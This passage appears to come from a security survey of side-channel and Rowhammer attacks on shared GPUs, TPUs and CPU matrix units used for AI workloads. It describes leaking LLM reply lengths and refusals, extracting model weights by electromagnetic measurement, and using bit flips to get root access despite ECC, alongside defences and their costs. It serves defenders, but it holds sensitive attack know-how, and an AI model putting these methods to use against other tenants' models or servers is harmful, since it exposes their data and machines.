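The slowdown in the attacker's reads depended mostly on how many different pages the victim wrote to. At a steady 4 GB per second, a victim that kept reusing a small region had almost no effect, while one that spread the same traffic over a large region slowed the reads by 80 nanoseconds. Song and colleagues attribute this to the extra table lookups. The slowdown disappeared when they switched off the IOMMU's translation and returned when they switched it back on. They did not observe the lookups directly, and they could not repeat the test on the other two machines because they did not administer them. Copies in the other direction, from main memory to the GPU, had no such effect.

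In a server with two CPU sockets, each with its own memory controller, a victim slowed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds when both used the same controller. When the victim used the other controller, the attacker's read time changed by 0.3 nanoseconds.

This leak is slow when used as a covert channel. Two cooperating programs exchanged 512 bits at 20 bits per second without an error, and in later runs at that speed 1 to 2% of the bits were wrong. Sending a 256-bit key would take about 13 seconds, but sending even a small model's weights would take decades.

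Song and colleagues also spied on language models that were partly stored in main memory because they were too big for the GPU, or were treated as if they were. Such a model writes to main memory throughout its reply, so the attacker's reads stay slow until the reply ends. The attacker learns from one run of the victim how the duration of the slow reads relates to the length of the reply, then uses this to estimate the reply's length in a fresh run.

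The table gives their results. Rank correlation is 1 if the attacker ranks the replies perfectly by length, and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the true one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the attacker's accuracy on refusals and its accuracy on answers, so guessing gives 50%. AUC is the probability that a reading taken while the victim is busy indicates more activity than one taken while it is idle, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

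| Victim | What the attacker tried to learn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, replies of set lengths | Length of each reply | Rank correlation 0.95 to 0.998 |
| Model that stops when it has finished | Length of each reply | Rank correlation 0.71 to 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Whether the model refused | Balanced accuracy 95.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Whether the model refused | 65% and 82% in two runs, failure in a third |
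| Llama 3.1 8B | Whether the model refused | Unreliable |
| Mistral 7B | Whether the model refused | No signal |
| 7B model on vLLM with LMCache | Whether the model was busy | AUC 0.495 to 0.497 |

An attacker who detects a refusal learns that the model treated a stranger's request as breaking its rules. But the attacker infers the refusal only from the shortness of the reply. Mistral 7B answered most of the forbidden prompts at full length, so for those prompts there was no refusal to detect.

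The correlations near 1 come only from runs in which the attacker could tell one request from the next, which it failed to do in three of nine fresh runs. Requests also had to be about two seconds apart, because they merged at gaps of a second or less, so a service with many simultaneous users would give the attacker little useful information. The server's memory had to be busy as well, though the attacker can create that load itself, at a cost. Song and colleagues also found that, on most models, sorting replies into short, medium and long worked no better than a simple measure of how busy the victim was, and they don't claim to beat such a measure.

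The most reassuring result is in the last row of the table, for the serving program vLLM with LMCache, which lets vLLM store intermediate results in main memory. Together they write in short bursts, and the attacker learned nothing in any of four configurations. In a separate test with artificial traffic, Song and colleagues found no leak when it averaged less than about 2 GB per second. But that limit comes from one run on one machine, and on their workstation a small model leaked information with traffic below 1 GB per second.

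The researchers tested the leak between processes, containers and Unix users, but not between virtual machines, which clouds usually use to rent out whole GPUs. Virtual machines on one server use the same memory controllers, so the leak may well cross between them, but the extra layer of address translation could change the signal. The paper is a preprint, and the researchers plan to tell hardware and cloud vendors about the leak but do not report having done so.

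An operator can prevent the leak by placing tenants on different memory controllers, usually by assigning them GPUs on different CPU sockets. Tenants who rent only CPU time should be separated too, because a CPU program could also detect a GPU's transfers. Turning off the IOMMU's translation would remove the signal on the workstation, but it is a poor remedy because the IOMMU also stops a GPU from reaching other people's memory. Tenants can protect themselves by choosing a GPU large enough to hold the whole model. Otherwise, they can keep writing to a constant 256 MB region so that different activities look alike. This reduced even a retrained attacker's success from 96% to 47%, no better than chance, but Song and colleagues have not measured how much it slows a real service.

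### Reaching the victim's machine

In each of these studies, the attacker already shares hardware with the victim because the researchers placed both themselves. In a cloud, the provider's scheduler decides where each virtual machine runs.

According to Zhao, Morrison and colleagues in *From Colocation to Exfiltration* (2025), cloud vendors doubt that side-channel attacks are practical because an attacker would struggle to get onto the same server as a chosen victim, and because other tenants' activity would obscure the signal. Zhao and colleagues developed techniques for each step of an attack and used a CPU cache to leak information between tenants on Google Cloud Run, a public service that runs customers' containers on servers that Google chooses. They describe this as the first such demonstration on that service.

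This answers the general objection that nobody can do it on a real cloud, but placement on GPUs could be easier or harder. It could be easier because a provider has far fewer GPU servers than CPU servers, so there are fewer places to search. It could be harder because GPUs cost much more per hour and each one has few neighbours.

Suppose a provider has 1,000 A10 cards, each divided among three virtual machines, and fills the places at random. Two of the other 2,999 places are on the same card as a given victim. An attacker who rents 100 of them shares the victim's card about 6.6% of the time. If the victim stays put and the attacker returns all 100 and tries again, the chance of sharing the card at least once in ten rounds is about half. Real schedulers don't place virtual machines at random, and Zhang, Marquez and colleagues mention earlier work by Fang and colleagues in which attackers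 manipulated a scheduler to land beside their targets more often. A provider may also limit how many GPUs a new customer can rent.

The attacker must also recognise the victim. If the victim runs a public chatbot, the attacker can send it requests and see whether their own readings change at the same moments. An attacker who doesn't care whom they spy on can skip the search and record whoever is next to them.

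None of this protects a shared laboratory server, where the users are already on the same machine. In a cloud, a tenant whose model is valuable enough to attract these attacks can rent every GPU in a server, or a host reserved for one customer, so that no other tenant is on the machine to carry them out.

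## Judging TPUs and other accelerators

Most published attacks on shared accelerators target GPUs, especially NVIDIA's. There is less work on other chips, and much of it assumes an attacker who holds a probe next to the chip and measures its electromagnetic radiation. A cloud tenant can't do that, but the provider's staff could, and so could anyone who buys a camera or drone containing the chip. Probe attacks therefore matter mainly to people who let others handle their hardware, while attacks by a program running on the same hardware matter to anyone who shares it.

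### Reading a network's design from an Edge TPU

Google's Edge TPU is a chip of about two watts that runs trained neural networks inside small devices. It is a different product from the TPUs in Google's data centres. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) used the electromagnetic radiation from an Edge TPU to recover the layer settings of the network it was running, such as each layer's type, size and number of filters, but did not recover the weights.

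They took the fan and heat sink off a Coral Dev Board, a small computer with an Edge TPU, and moved a probe over the chip in a 10-by-10 grid to find the strongest signal. They then recorded the radiation while the unknown network processed an input, and worked through its layers in order:

1. The attacker builds a one-layer network for each of about 5,500 possible settings, runs them all on the same chip, and records the radiation from each.
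2. The attacker compares these recordings with the start of the victim's. The best match gives the settings of the victim's first layer and shows where that layer ends.
3. The attacker keeps that layer, tries every possible setting for the next one, and continues until the victim's recording runs out.

The order matters because earlier layers determine the size of a layer's input, and therefore the layer's pattern. An attacker who trained a classifier in advance would have to cover about 25 million combinations for the first two layers alone. Working in order limits this to 5,500 combinations per layer. It also lets the attacker recover a network that nobody has seen before, whereas the fingerprinting attacks on GPUs could only identify models from a known list.

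Across 18 image-processing networks, the method got 99.91% of the settings right on average and made no errors on 14 of the networks. The mistakes were small, such as finding 963 units in a layer that had 965. Each layer takes about three hours, so a network with 28 layers would take three and a half days, and the largest in the test, with 242 layers, would take about a month.

The accuracy figure assumes that the attacker correctly guessed some of the connections between layers. In 17 of the 18 networks, some layers combine the outputs of two earlier layers, and the radiation does not show where the second output came from. An attacker can sometimes find out by setting the weights of the victim's layers to zero one at a time, but that requires some control over the victim's model. Kurian and colleagues found that a wrong guess did not spoil the recovery of later layers.

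The attacker also has to run many networks of their own on the device and choose the victim's inputs. Someone who has bought and opened the device may be able to do this. A customer renting time on a TPU in Google's cloud cannot place the probe, so *TPUXtract* is not evidence of a leak between tenants.

### Reading weights from a small GPU

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of measurement to recover weights from NVIDIA's Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, small boards with a GPU for products such as smart cameras. According to *CloakLM* (2026), attacks that time a shared link reveal only coarse properties, such as a model's size or architecture. Radiation can reveal more because its strength depends on the values being processed. The signal is stronger when more bits in a register change.

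A convolution, the main operation in many image classifiers, multiplies inputs by weights and adds the products to a running total. An attacker who knows the inputs can guess the first weight and calculate how many bits of the total should change for each of many inputs. If the guess is right, the measured radiation rises and falls with the prediction. The attacker then knows the running total and can move on to the next weight. A 16-bit weight between −5 and 5 has about 35,000 possible values, few enough to try them all.

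The attack is difficult because a GPU runs many threads at once, and their varying timing adds noise. On the Jetson Nano, the researchers needed up to 20 million recordings, which took ten days to collect and another day or two to align. Each weight then took about six minutes to calculate. They recovered 9,564 parameters from two layers of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of parameters. On the Orin Nano they recovered 316, all from the first layer. Deeper layers on that board combine four weights in each step, so an attacker would have to guess all four together from about four billion possibilities.

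Extracting a million weights at six minutes each would take more than 11 years on one machine, although the work is easy to divide among many machines. The researchers say they lacked the resources to extract a whole model, but that a well-funded company or a state would have them. The attacker must also already know the network's design and have an identical board to practise on.

Horvath and colleagues expect the method to work on data-centre GPUs at a higher cost, perhaps with several probes to cover all the active compute units, but they did not test one. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access. A data centre can do that, though its customers have to trust that it does. A company that sells a camera with its model inside can't prevent the buyer from having physical access to the camera.

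For such companies, *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that needs no change to the chip or its firmware. The team trained several versions of each layer, with different weights but nearly the same accuracy, and had the device choose among them at random for every input, so that repeated measurements no longer describe one fixed set of weights. On an Edge TPU, this pushed the leak below the detection threshold of a standard statistical test for most of a network and changed accuracy by less than 1%. The device has to compute every version of a convolutional layer and discard the results it doesn't need, so using two versions takes about twice the computation for those layers. The defence protects only the weights. Kurian and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew the layer settings, which their own attack, *TPUXtract*, recovers.

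### Google's data-centre TPUs

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv in 2026 found no attack by one tenant of a data-centre TPU on another, though they could have missed attacks reported only in the news or on the wider web. The paper *TPUXtract* lists 19 earlier attacks on neural networks running on microcontrollers, CPUs, GPUs, FPGAs and small inference chips, and none targeted a data-centre TPU. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that TPUs and other custom chips may leak through their power use and radiation, but the attacks they cite in support are on FPGAs and experimental accelerators.

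The reasons for this gap are uncertain. Google may usually give each customer whole TPU chips, which would leave no other customer on the chip to attack. Few outside researchers are likely to have low-level access to TPUs, and much of the GPU work depended on such access, through a modified driver or the researchers' own server.

If the first explanation is right, the way Google allocates the chips makes customers safer. If the second is right, the lack of published leaks is very little evidence of safety. A customer with sensitive work can ask Google whether anyone else uses the same chip or host server, and whether Google clears the chip's memory before the next customer gets it. The host matters even if the chips are separate, because Song and colleagues found a leak between two GPUs that shared only the server's main memory.

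### Memory traffic and power on inference chips

Chips designed only to run trained networks are often called neural processing units (NPUs). Banerjee, Wei and colleagues showed in *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021) that an NPU's memory traffic can reveal a network's design even if the system encrypts both the data and the addresses. Because a model's weights seldom fit on the chip, the NPU loads them from main memory in blocks. The best block size differs between layers, so the traffic changes as the network moves from one layer to the next.

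The researchers tested this with six image classifiers on an open NPU design running on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. The attacker had to find where each layer began and then identify its type and dimensions. It found 73.9% of the boundaries between layers, but in ResNet-50, the deepest network, only a third of the boundaries it reported were real. It identified 95.3% of the layers correctly, but only when the researchers gave it the true boundaries. With those boundaries, layer duration alone identified 82.6%, so the traffic pattern added only 12.7 percentage points.

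The attacker in this test was a malicious hypervisor, which read a traffic counter 250,000 times a second. Banerjee et al. argue that an ordinary tenant on the same NPU could get the same information by watching its own transfers slow down, but they did not test this. Miao et al. and Song et al. have since exploited similar contention on GPUs, but neither recovered a neural network layer by layer.

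Banerjee and colleagues also modified the NPU to send traffic at a constant rate, filling quiet periods with fake requests. After that, at most 3% of the boundaries the attacker reported were real. Inference became 14.6% slower on average and 19.3% slower in the worst case. Tenants can't make this change because it is part of the chip's design.

A tenant on a shared FPGA can monitor other circuits' power use without a physical probe. It loads its own circuits, and these can include a sensor for changes in the chip's supply voltage, which shifts with the power that other circuits draw. In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026), the attacker collects power measurements from the same FPGA as the victim and infers the class of the victim's input image. In medical screening, that could reveal whether a scan was classified as malignant. The attacker must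 already know the network's design, and sharing one FPGA among customers is still mostly a research idea, though cloud providers are exploring it.

### GATEBLEED and Intel's matrix unit

Since the fourth generation of its Xeon server processors, Intel has built a matrix-multiplication unit, Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), into the CPU cores. AMX lets a server run neural networks without a GPU, and because it is part of the CPU, a leak through it can affect tenants who never rent an accelerator.

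To save power, the processor switches AMX off in stages when nothing uses it (power gating), and switching it back on takes time. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) found that one multiplication took about 50 clock cycles if the unit had just been in use, and about 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 cycles after progressively longer pauses. The longest delay is about 10 microseconds. Intel had not documented these stages. The researchers found the same pattern at every clock speed and power limit they tried, and with every value they multiplied, which rules out the causes of several earlier CPU leaks.

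An attacker can run one AMX multiplication, time it, and learn how recently another program used the unit. Kalyanapu and colleagues used this for membership inference, which means finding out whether a particular item was in a model's training data. Membership can itself be sensitive, for example if the model learned from one clinic's patient records.

The victim was a 24-layer Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It skipped the remaining layers if it was confident enough after layer 12. Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training, so they exit early more often on those inputs. An early exit changes when the model last used AMX, which changes how long the attacker's multiplication takes. The attacker correctly identified 78% of the training examples and 84% of the other inputs, an average of 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

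In a separate test, Kalyanapu and colleagues detected the early exit itself without error, so most of the membership errors probably arise because a model's confidence is only loosely related to whether an input was in its training data. Better timing measurements would not fix this, because some unfamiliar inputs are easy and some training examples remain hard.

As with fingerprinting, the score is misleading when few of the attacker's candidates are real targets. If only 10 of 1,000 inputs had been in the training data, the attacker would find about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 158 others, so about one in 20 flagged inputs would be a real match.

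The attack also has several requirements:

- The attacker's program must run on the same CPU core as the victim's model, taking turns with it. Being elsewhere on the same server is not enough, because each core's AMX unit has its own power state.
- The model must do its matrix multiplications on AMX. A model that runs entirely on a GPU gives the attacker nothing to time.
- The model's use of AMX must depend on its input, as it does with an early exit. A network that runs every layer for every input lacks this signal.
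- The attacker must be able to submit the input in question, or know when the model is processing it.

A GATEBLEED attacker does not need administrator rights, the model's weights or even its answers. Hiding a model's confidence scores, a common defence against membership inference, therefore doesn't help. Monitoring doesn't help much either. Kalyanapu and colleagues retrained three research systems that use a CPU's performance counters to detect attacks, and none caught more than 10% of the GATEBLEED attacks.

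The researchers also used the signal to identify which expert a mixture-of-experts model had chosen. They were always right when the two experts differed by at least eight layers. With a difference of two layers, they were right 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Many mixture-of-experts models have experts of equal size, so the perfect accuracy may not carry over to them.

Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 Lenovo released server firmware that mitigates the most serious variants. Kalyanapu and colleagues also measured the overhead of several other defences. Holding AMX in one power state makes every multiplication take the same time, but it either uses more power or reduces speed. The operating system can instead reset AMX whenever the core switches programs, so that no program starts with a unit another program has just used.

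| Defence | Extra power | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AMX fully on | 12% | None |
| Hold it in the first power-saving stage | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Hold it in the second stage | 5% | 11.1% |
| Hold it in the deepest stage | None | 35% |
| Reset at each switch, fewer than 10 switches a second | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| Reset at each switch, about 1,000 switches a second | 11.6% | 30% |

Resetting adds little overhead on a server that runs a few long jobs, but much more on one that constantly switches between small ones. An operator who can't change the firmware or the operating system can give each tenant its own CPU cores, which keeps an attacker off the core where the signal is. Tenants on cheap virtual machines that share cores should assume that a neighbour can see when they use AMX.

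## Protecting shared GPU memory from induced bit flips

Unlike a timing leak, which only reveals information about another tenant's work, a Rowhammer attack changes the data itself. The attacker reads some rows of a memory chip so fast that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Researchers discovered the effect in ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago, and in 2025 a University of Toronto group showed it on a discrete graphics card for the first time.

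### How reading memory can change it

A GPU's device memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and the chip opens a whole row even to read a single number. Cells slowly lose their charge, so the memory controller has to refresh every row regularly. In GDDR6, the memory on many graphics and workstation cards, this happens at least once every 32 milliseconds.

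Opening a memory row makes cells in the neighbouring rows lose charge a little faster. If a program opens the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, a neighbouring cell can lose enough charge that its bit reads as the opposite value. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *GPUThor* that the most sensitive cells on four NVIDIA workstation cards flipped after 12,300 to 15,800 openings. The attacker opens only its own rows, so the page tables do not block the attack.

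Memory makers responded by building a countermeasure, Target Row Refresh, into the chip. It detects rows that programs open unusually often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh, but it can track only a few rows at once. An attacker can open many decoy rows so that the extra refreshes go to the decoys' neighbours. Opening decoys leaves less time to open the rows next to the target data, which kept the first GPU attacks weak.

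### What error correction can repair

Error-correcting code (ECC) is the second line of defence. The memory stores a few check bits with each block of data, and the hardware uses them to find errors when it reads the block. The most common kind of ECC corrects one flipped bit per block and detects two.

A small example shows how error correction works. A block has 16 bits in positions 0 to 15, of which 11 hold data and five are check bits. When the hardware writes the block, it sets the check bits so that the number of ones is even and the position numbers of all the ones combine to zero. To combine two numbers, the hardware writes them in binary and puts a 1 wherever their digits differ and a 0 elsewhere. For example, 5 (0101) and 9 (1001) combine to 12 (1100). If one bit flips, the number of ones becomes odd, and the combined number is the position of the flipped bit.

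| Flipped positions | Number of ones | Combined number | What the hardware does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Odd | 9 | Flips position 9 back | Correct data |
| 5 and 9 | Even | 12 | Reports an error that it can't correct | The work stops |
| 5, 9 and 10 | Odd | 6 | Flips position 6 | Four wrong bits and no alarm |

In the last row, three flips look the same as a single flip at position 6. The hardware so flips that bit, which was correct, and the block then follows both rules again.

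ECC on a real GPU uses larger blocks. NVIDIA doesn't publish its code, but Lin, Qu and colleagues infer from the errors they caused that it protects each 16 bytes of data with one byte of check bits. On the workstation cards they tested, the GPU silently corrects a single flip and adds one to a counter. After a double flip, it stops every kernel, and nobody can use the card until someone resets it. ECC thus turns many corruptions into crashes, which is better for a model's owner but still lets a hostile tenant stop everyone's work.

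### From a wrong weight to control of the server

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, tested three NVIDIA GPUs for induced bit flips. They found eight flips in four banks (separate blocks of rows) of an RTX A6000, a 48 GB workstation card with GDDR6 memory. They found none on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080.

Even so few flips can ruin a neural network. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack cut a model's accuracy from 80% to below 1%. This can happen because some bits affect a weight's value far more than others. In the 16-bit number format many models use, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which overwhelms everything else the layer calculates. NVIDIA advised its customers to turn on ECC, which was sound advice at the time because all eight flips were single-bit errors, which ECC can correct.

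In 2026, three teams attacked page tables instead of model weights. A bit flip in an entry's page number redirects one of the attacker's own addresses to a different page. The teams arranged the memory so that the new page was part of the attacker's page tables. The attacker could then write any entries there and reach any address on the card, including other tenants' data.

The attacker can also change the flag that marks whether a page is in the GPU's memory or the server's, and so make the GPU read and write the server's main memory directly. The server's IOMMU can prevent this by checking the GPU's accesses against a list of addresses that the operating system permits. But many servers run without it. According to *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026), the IOMMU is off by default in the BIOS settings, which a computer loads before its operating system.

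Hu, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *GDDRHammer*, gained access to all of a server's main memory when its IOMMU was off. They also tested 25 NVIDIA cards from two generations and found that nearly every RTX A6000 was vulnerable, so the problem was not peculiar to the Toronto group's card. They induced an average of 129 flips per bank, about 64 times as many as *GPUHammer*.

*GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to the GeForce RTX 3060, a widely used desktop card. The attack corrupted the directory one level above the page tables, where a single flip was enough. Tom's Hardware reported 1,171 flips on the RTX 3060 and 202 on an A6000. Wan and colleagues reached the server's memory only without an IOMMU, so Tom's Hardware was wrong to say that the attack works "even when" the IOMMU is off.

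The third attack, GPUBreach, works with the IOMMU on. The driver and the GPU exchange messages through a part of main memory, so the IOMMU has to let the GPU write there. Lin, Yan and colleagues changed data there that the driver trusted, which made the driver write outside its own memory. Since the driver runs inside the operating-system kernel, this gave them a root shell, a command line with full control of the server. Gururaj Saileshwar, one of the researchers, told The Hacker News (2026) that the attack exploits memory-safety bugs in NVIDIA's driver. Software updates can fix such bugs but can't stop the bits from flipping.

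| Attack | Cards on which it produced flips | What the attacker reached | Host's IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Another user's model weights | Made no difference |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | All GPU memory and all main memory | Had to be off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | All GPU memory, main memory and root access | Had to be off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | All GPU memory and a root shell | Could be on |

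ECC was off in GPUHammer, GDDRHammer and GPUBreach, and it would have corrected the single flips that all four attacks relied on.

The IOMMU does not protect data in the GPU's own memory. In GPUBreach, an attacker time-sharing a GPU with a victim stole secret keys from NVIDIA's post-quantum cryptography library. Lin, Yan and colleagues also copied a language model's weights. In another test, they changed one instruction in the copy of NVIDIA's matrix library in GPU memory, which reduced models' accuracy from as high as 80% to 0%. Checking the weights would not detect this attack because it leaves them unchanged.

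### GPUThor

ECC was an effective defense against induced bit flips for about a year, until the Toronto group published GPUThor in August 2026. GPUThor flips bits so often that some blocks end up with two or three flips.

Lin, Qu and colleagues improved on earlier attacks in two ways. First, they found a form of request that the GPU doesn't merge. A GPU tends to merge repeated requests for the same row, so attempts to hammer one row harder often had no effect. Second, they found that the chip's own countermeasure acts much less often than earlier researchers had assumed, so they could spend more time on target rows and less on decoys. Together, these changes allowed up to 110,000 openings of a target row between two refreshes, 6.6 times as many as GPUHammer. By that ratio, GPUHammer had managed about 17,000, barely above the minimum for the most sensitive cells.

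With ECC off, the four cards produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte. The RTX A5000 had the most, followed by the A6000, the A4500 and the A4000. The team extrapolated these rates from four banks on each card, a quarter or half a gigabyte. It tested only one card of each model, so the A5000's high rate may not be typical of that model. The best attack on ordinary DDR4 memory produces about 550,000 flips per gigabyte.

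More flips also make a takeover much faster, because only a flip in the right part of a page-table entry is useful. With GPUHammer's method, finding a useful flip on the A6000 took more than 20 of the attack's 21.9 hours. GPUThor found one in about 20 seconds and completed the attack in 1.1 minutes. ECC was again off. On the A5000, even GPUHammer's method needed only 6.9 minutes.

If *n* flips land at random among *N* blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is about *n*² / (2*N*), so ten times as many flips give a hundred times as many double flips. On the A5000, Lin, Qu and colleagues caused 94,389 flips in a quarter of a gigabyte, which contains 16.8 million blocks of 16 bytes. The formula gives about 266 double flips, and they counted 306. For GPUHammer's eight flips on the A6000, it gives about a one-in-a-million chance of a double flip.

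With ECC still off, the four cards together had 387 double flips and two triple flips, both on the A5000. ECC would not have corrected these flips if it had been on.

### Whether the takeover worked with ECC on

Press reports disagree on whether GPUThor lets an attacker run arbitrary code. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) describes a root shell on all four cards with error correction (ECC) on. Enoch Root's *GPUThor* (2026), written for the security company Kaspersky, claims that the researchers could not show that an attacker can run arbitrary code.

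With ECC on, Lin, Qu and colleagues got root access only on the A6000, which they owned. The other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that gave them no way to turn ECC on. The Next Web and TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) incorrectly report two triple errors with ECC on. Those errors came from the A5000 with ECC off. With ECC on, the A6000 produced 94 double errors and one triple error in four banks.

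The group had two ways to gain root access. The first used the triple error. The hardware treated it as a single flip and changed a fourth bit, as in the last row of the worked example, and the program continued with a corrupted page-table entry. The GPUBreach method then gave a root shell, even with the IOMMU on.

The second used double errors, which ECC does detect. After finding one, the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the running kernels, and in that time a kernel can still use the corrupted entry. Of the 94 double errors, 26 were in a place the attacker could use. The attacker needed less than a millisecond to overwrite the main-memory record of its permissions, and it kept its new rights after the GPU crashed. This worked only with the IOMMU off, and the researchers assumed that the attacker already knew the record's address from a separate leak.

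ECC still slowed the attack greatly. Finding usable errors took about four days, and the takeover then took less than two minutes. The researchers had the card to themselves and did not test whether other tenants' activity would disturb the search. However, the four banks searched are only about 1% of the A6000's memory, so the rest of the card probably contains more triple errors.

Crashing the card is much easier. With ECC on, the A6000 suffered about one double-bit error per hour of hammering. Lin, Qu and colleagues estimate that a cloud server takes about 0.3 hours to come back after each one, so an attacker could keep it out of service 22.7% of the time. After each double-bit error, the GPU replaces the damaged row with one of the bank's eight spares at its next reset. After 18 hours, one bank on the A6000 had used all its spares, and the card reported a fault that would entitle its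 owner to a warranty replacement.

### Which cards have shown flips

These studies all used NVIDIA cards and reported bit flips only on cards from the 2020 Ampere generation with GDDR6 memory. Other GDDR6 cards, including some Ampere ones, have shown none. In the table below, HBM is the stacked memory on most large data-centre GPUs.

| Memory | Flips found | Tested without flips |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 and RTX 3060 | A10, L4, L40, laptop RTX 3080, Ada-generation workstation cards |
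| GDDR6X | None | RTX 4090 |
| GDDR7 | None | Some cards, according to Tom's Hardware |
| HBM2 and HBM2e | None | A30, A100 |
| HBM3 and later | None | No test reported |

Finding no flips on a card is only weak evidence that it is safe. Lin, Qu and colleagues tested just one gigabyte on each card where they found none, using patterns developed on vulnerable cards. They say that the cards without flips may have a different countermeasure that needs a more sophisticated attack, or may not be vulnerable at all. Such results can also change quickly. The known rate on the A6000 rose from 16 flips per gigabyte in July 2025 to more than 114,000 in August 2026, on the same hardware.

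The gap matters most for the H100, H200 and Blackwell cards, which now handle much of the computing in data centres. Their memory has an additional error-correcting code inside the chip, which is always on, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. This code can hide single flips from an attacker looking for weak cells, but Lin, Qu and colleagues point out that it doesn't stop multiple flips and that other researchers have already defeated it in DDR5 memory. Lin, Yan and colleagues read NVIDIA's security notice on Rowhammer as allowing that Hopper and Blackwell cards may also be affected.

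No one in these studies has produced even a single bit flip on an A100, so the claim in some reports that GPUThor's takeover can work there depends on whether a triple flip can be induced. The A100 uses ECC of the same strength, so a triple flip should have the same effect.

AMD's cards are also untested here. In a bulletin on GPUHammer, AMD lists the Radeon products that use GDDR6 and recommends ECC, which it says will correct or report the bit flips. That advice predates GPUThor and follows the same reasoning as NVIDIA's earlier advice.

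### What each defence costs and leaves open

NVIDIA published new guidance in August 2026, shortly before GPUThor became public. OSG (2026), whose members pool their computers for research, summarises it for its administrators. NVIDIA recommends turning on ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, reviewing who shares each GPU, and using data-centre cards where more assurance is needed. NVIDIA no longer treats ECC as a complete defence, and a driver update alone doesn't solve the problem.

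| Defence | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ECC | Up to 10% of speed and about 6% of memory | Crashes, and takeover after days of preparation |
| IOMMU | These studies give no figure | All data on the card, and the route through the driver |
| MIG | Tenants can't use each other's idle capacity | Untested against Rowhammer |
| No untrusted tenants on the same card | Idle capacity that nobody else may use | Attacks on the server by the one tenant |
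| Replacing the card | The price of a new one | Flips that nobody has found yet |

ECC is worth its overhead on any GDDR6 card that runs code from people the operator doesn't fully trust. It stops all the attacks that came before GPUThor, and on the A6000 it lengthened an attack from about a minute to four days. Yet it is often off. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud providers that rent out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. Customers of the provider that Lin, Qu and colleagues used can't turn it on themselves, so they can only ask the provider or choose another card.

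The IOMMU blocks the direct path to main memory, the only path that GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUThor's double errors used. NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the server. That is fair for those attacks but too optimistic for GPUThor's triple error, which gave root access with the IOMMU on. Administrators should also check that the IOMMU is enforcing its list, because enabling it in the BIOS doesn't guarantee this.

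Monitoring adds little overhead and works best with ECC on, because the GPU then counts the flips it corrects. An attacker who spends days searching for bits to flip should cause many of these errors. But the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stops, so an operator has to read it often and treat a high count that has nearly stopped rising as a warning. The GPU handles a miscorrected triple-bit error as an ordinary correction, so it doesn't appear as a failure.

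MIG's protection is harder to judge. A row can only disturb other rows in the same bank, so most flips should land in the attacker's own memory slice. But the attacker's page tables are also in device memory, and a corrupted entry might point to a page in another user's slice. It is unknown whether the hardware would block that access, because Lin, Yan and colleagues did not study MIG or virtual GPUs. They reasoned that operators mainly use these features on server cards with HBM, where no attack has produced flips. The five models known to be vulnerable are workstation and desktop cards, so their owners will rarely choose between MIG and time slicing.

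For those cards, the safest policy is not to let untrusted tenants take turns on them. The owner gives up the savings from sharing, but an attacker who reads the card's memory won't find another tenant's weights or keys there. The server is still exposed, because GPUBreach and GPUThor need only one ordinary account that can run GPU code. On a server that gives each container its own A6000, a hostile tenant could take over the host and every other container. Even a single-user workstation is at risk if the user runs a stranger's program, because the program could gain rights the user never gave it.

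Replacing the card removes the known problem, and it may be the only satisfactory choice for an operator who rents GPUs to the public. Data-centre cards from the A100 onwards can also stop just the affected program after an error they can't correct, so one tenant's crash needn't interrupt the others. For a laboratory whose users all have accounts and work for the same employer, ECC, the IOMMU and regular checks of the error counts are probably enough, at least until the attack code becomes public in November 2026.

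More complete repairs have to come from the manufacturers. Memory chips could count how often each row opens and refresh its neighbours before their bits flip, or use a stronger error-correcting code that corrects several flips per block. Both need new hardware, but NVIDIA could make one useful change in its driver. The driver initially puts page tables in a region far from users' data, but when that region is full, it takes more space from the memory that users share. Lin, Yan and colleagues note that their attack would fail if page tables always stayed in a separate region. They have not tested such a driver, and flips could still corrupt weights directly, but the change would remove the step that turns a flipped bit into control of the machine.

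An operator who suspects a takeover can't undo it by resetting the GPU. A reset clears the corrupted page tables, but an intruder with root access may have changed software elsewhere on the server.

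## Removing malicious code that could outlast a tenant

An intruder who has taken over a server may have hidden code in several places that need different remedies. A provider has the same problem after renting out a whole server, even if nobody has noticed an attack, because the customer had administrator rights and may have changed anything those rights allow.

The table orders malicious code by what it can survive.

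| What the code survives | Where it sits | Rights the attacker needs | What removes it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The end of its process | A kernel still running on the GPU | Administrator on the host | GPU reset | Research from before 2019 |
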